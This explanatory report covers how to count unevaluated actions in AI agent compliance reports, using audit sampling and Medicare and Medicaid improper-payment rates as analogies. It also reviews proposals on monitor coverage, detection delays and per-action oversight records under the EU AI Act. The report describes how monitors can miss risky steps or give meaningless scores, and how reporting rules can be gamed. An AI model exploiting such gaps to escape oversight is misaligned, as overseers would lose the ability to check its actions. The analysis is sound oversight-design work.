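An operator should count oversight failures separately from violations by the agent. If the policy requires a verdict on every high-stakes action, oversight failed on exactly 8,000 of the 20,000 in the example log, or 40%. But counting all 8,000 as violations by the agent would give a high-stakes violation rate of 43.7%, when the true rate is 13.5%.

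Auditors often work with small samples, where a few missing documents can change the conclusion. In one of the PCAOB's examples, an auditor tolerates a deviation rate of up to 5% and tests 60 items. If the auditor finds no deviations, the risk that the true rate is above 5% may be acceptably low, but with two or more it may be too high. Two lost files, if they count as deviations, could therefore lead the auditor to fail a control that had worked every time.

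### Missing documents in Medicare and Medicaid

US government health programmes use a similar rule on a much larger scale. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) estimates how much the programmes pay out improperly each year. It counts a payment as improper if reviewers had too little information to tell whether it was proper.

CMS's *Fiscal Year 2025 Improper Payments Fact Sheet* (2026) reports an improper payment rate of 6.55%, or $28.83 billion, for traditional Medicare, which pays doctors and hospitals directly. The rate was 7.66% the previous year. MedPAC (2026), the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, puts the total at $56.7 billion once private Medicare plans and drug coverage are included. Both state that not all improper payments are fraud or abuse.

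The Medicaid figures show how much missing documents can matter. Medicaid covers people with low incomes, and states run it under federal rules. The Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *CMS Quietly Releases Medicaid State Improper Payment Rates for 2025* (2026) explains that contractors review a sample of claims from 17 states each year, and that a claim counts as improper if it doesn't fully comply with the rules. CMS reports the share of improper payments caused by insufficient documentation for both Medicaid and the Children's Health Insurance Program (CHIP). The last column of the table excludes those payments from the improper total.

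| | Published improper payment rate | Share due to insufficient documentation | Rate if all those payments were proper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicaid | 6.12% | 77.17% | 1.40% |
| CHIP | 7.05% | 56.07% | 3.10% |

The published rates make the two programmes look similar, but CHIP's rate is more than twice Medicaid's once documentation problems are left out. The true difference depends on how many of the poorly documented payments were proper. Readers can work out the range of possible differences only because CMS gives the share due to documentation. The fact sheet doesn't give that share for traditional Medicare's 6.55% rate.

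Changes in record-keeping rules can also look like changes in behaviour. Medicaid's improper payment rate rose from 5.09% to 6.12% in a year. CMS attributes the increase to the end of pandemic exemptions, when states had to resume checks on patients' eligibility and on healthcare providers. A payment that met the relaxed rules could count as improper under the full rules, even if the patient and the treatment were the same.

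Some improper payments cost the government nothing extra. In a programme that subsidises private health insurance, about 43% of improper payments went to the right recipient for the right amount but broke a procedural rule. Similarly, an agent that makes a legitimate transfer without the required approval violates the policy, but an operator should not present the transfer as money lost.

How a report treats missing evidence matters most when a rate has to stay below a limit. US law sets a 10% limit for improper payments, and traditional Medicare has been below it for nine years in a row. If the same limit applied to violations in the example log, counting unevaluated actions as violations would put the operator over it at 10.9%, although the true rate is 2.9%.

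### What each rule rewards

An operator can change its published rate by changing how often the evaluator abstains. The rule for missing verdicts determines whether more or fewer abstentions make the rate look better. The table compares four such rules on the example log. The last column uses the earlier example of forced verdicts, in which the evaluator catches 40% of the hidden violations and raises no false alarms.

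| Treatment of unevaluated actions | Compliance rate with abstentions | Compliance rate with forced verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 99.0% | 98.3% |
| Count them as compliant | 99.1% | 98.3% |
| Count them as violations | 89.1% | 98.3% |
| Use the rate from a random follow-up | 97.1% | 98.3% |

Leaving unevaluated actions out of the compliance rate, or counting them as compliant, rewards the operator for skipping hard cases. Counting them as violations instead rewards the operator for forcing verdicts on those cases. Forced verdicts would then raise the compliance rate by 9.2 percentage points, even though the agent's behaviour would be unchanged and 1,200 violations would be wrongly judged compliant.

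Counting unevaluated actions as violations also rewards operators for finding evidence about them. If the operator matched 4,000 of the unevaluated high-stakes actions to approved invoices, proving that they complied, the compliance rate would rise from 89.1% to 93.1%. But readers can't tell from the rate alone whether it improved because the operator found better evidence or because the oversight system was forced to guess.

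Following up on a random sample of unevaluated actions still leaves some incentive to force verdicts. Forcing a verdict on every action leaves none to sample and raises the published rate from 97.1% to 98.3%. The operator can prevent this by labelling verdicts that the evaluator would otherwise have withheld and including those actions in the random sample. The estimate then depends on what reviewers find, whether verdicts were withheld or forced.

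Counting unevaluated actions as violations can also exaggerate differences between agents. The second agent from the earlier comparison had 99% coverage and a reported compliance rate of 98.0%. Counting its unevaluated actions as violations would lower its rate to 97.0%, compared with 89.1% for the agent in the example log. The second agent's true rate is higher by only 0.7 percentage points.

A milder option is to apply the auditors' rule only to the random follow-up. In the earlier example, reviewers couldn't decide 40 of the 400 sampled actions. Counting those 40 as violations gives an overall violation rate of 3.7%, compared with 2.7% if they all complied. Apart from sampling error, the rule can overstate the rate by at most one percentage point, and the operator still has a reason to preserve evidence. This is also closer to what auditors do, since both standards apply the rule to items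 in the auditor's sample.

### Proposals for AI agents

GovAI recommends that AI companies publish the fraction of model outputs they monitor for each type of deployment. Suppose a company monitors 99.9% of 10 million outputs from coding agents and none of 1 million outputs from training runs. Its overall coverage is 90.8%, but a report on coding agents alone would give 99.9%. A breakdown by deployment type would show that the training runs were unmonitored. The company would also need to report coverage by risk group, because the monitors could still have skipped the riskiest actions within each type.

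GovAI also recommends publishing the time between an attack and its detection. This matters because the monitoring it studied reviews actions only after they happen. If reviews take five days and a monthly report closes on the last day of the month, about a sixth of the month's actions won't have verdicts yet. The report should list those separately as pending and give the date counting stopped.

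GovAI wants figures on synthetic attacks but notes that they are informative only if the attacks resemble real ones. As far as it knows, only Anthropic and OpenAI have published anything about this kind of monitoring.

*Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (Solozobov, 2026) proposes a stricter requirement for safety evaluations, under which a run passes only if an identified monitor has scored every step where the agent used a risky tool. Two invented runs of a payments agent illustrate the check. Each has three risky steps and the same named monitor. In the first, the monitor scored all three steps, so coverage is 1.0 and the run passes. In the second, it scored only one and missed a transfer and a deletion, so coverage is 0.333 and the run fails. Checking only for the monitor's name would have passed both runs.

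Requiring a score for every risky step prevents a high average from hiding one unchecked transfer, but the requirement becomes very hard to meet in long runs. If a monitor has a 99% chance of scoring each risky step, independently of the others, a run with 50 risky steps will fail about 39% of the time. That failure rate may be acceptable before a release, when the operator can repair the monitor and score the run again. Pass/fail results would be a poor summary of a month of ordinary use, because a run with one missing score and a run with 50 would both count as failures.

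The result also depends on which tools count as risky. Each team makes its own list, and by default the check covers every step that uses a tool. A team could pass more runs by shortening the list, so the report should include it. A monitor could also pass by giving every action the same meaningless score. Solozobov states that the check measures whether a monitor scored a step, and that the score may still be wrong.

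Some benchmarks already report missing scores. Solozobov cites MonitoringBench, which tests how well monitors detect attacks. One of its scoring methods returned usable scores for roughly 99% to 100% of complete runs, and two others did so for about 95%.

Solozobov also scored four recorded agent runs from 0 to 1 on how well they documented twelve kinds of evidence, such as the model version, the tools and the identity of the evaluator. Two public recordings, one of a coding task and one of web research, both scored 0.458 but had different gaps. The coding record didn't identify an evaluator. The web-research record did, but its account of messages and tool calls was incomplete. An auditor therefore needs the list of gaps as well as the score.

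Neither public recording contained evidence about retries, errors or timeouts. An operator with logs like these couldn't fill in the rows for failed checks in the first table above.

Wang, who works at a company, proposes that governance systems disclose how enforceable their approvals are and whether the records of each stage are complete, partial or absent. But "partial" could mean that 99% of the records exist or only 10%, so an audit report still needs counts.

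Some of the debate in Europe is about how detailed the evidence of oversight must be. *Article 14 at runtime*, a European Commission forum post about the EU AI Act's article on human oversight, argues that overseers need a recorded decision and a reason for every consequential action an agent attempts, not just monthly averages. The post promotes an open-source tool for producing such records, and it is an opinion about the law rather than official guidance.

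The proposed record allows three decisions: permitted, sent to human review or denied. An action that ran because the check timed out fits none of them. The log would need a fourth entry for actions without a decision. Otherwise, the operator might record them as permitted and lose the information needed to calculate coverage.

An audit report can usefully include both the agent's permissions and a record of each action. The permissions show what the agent could have done during an unevaluated action, which can narrow the worst-case range, and the record shows how many actions went unevaluated. A commenter on the post objects that regulators don't review every keystroke of every bank employee, and that organisations should first have to justify the permissions they give an agent. A reply points out that banks do score every transaction automatically and send only a small share to people.

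According to the post, the largest uncertainty that companies using AI agents report is whether the organisations that assess compliance with the Act want records of each action, records of each session or daily totals. An operator that records each action can produce any of the three, but one that keeps only daily totals can't later work out which actions went unevaluated.
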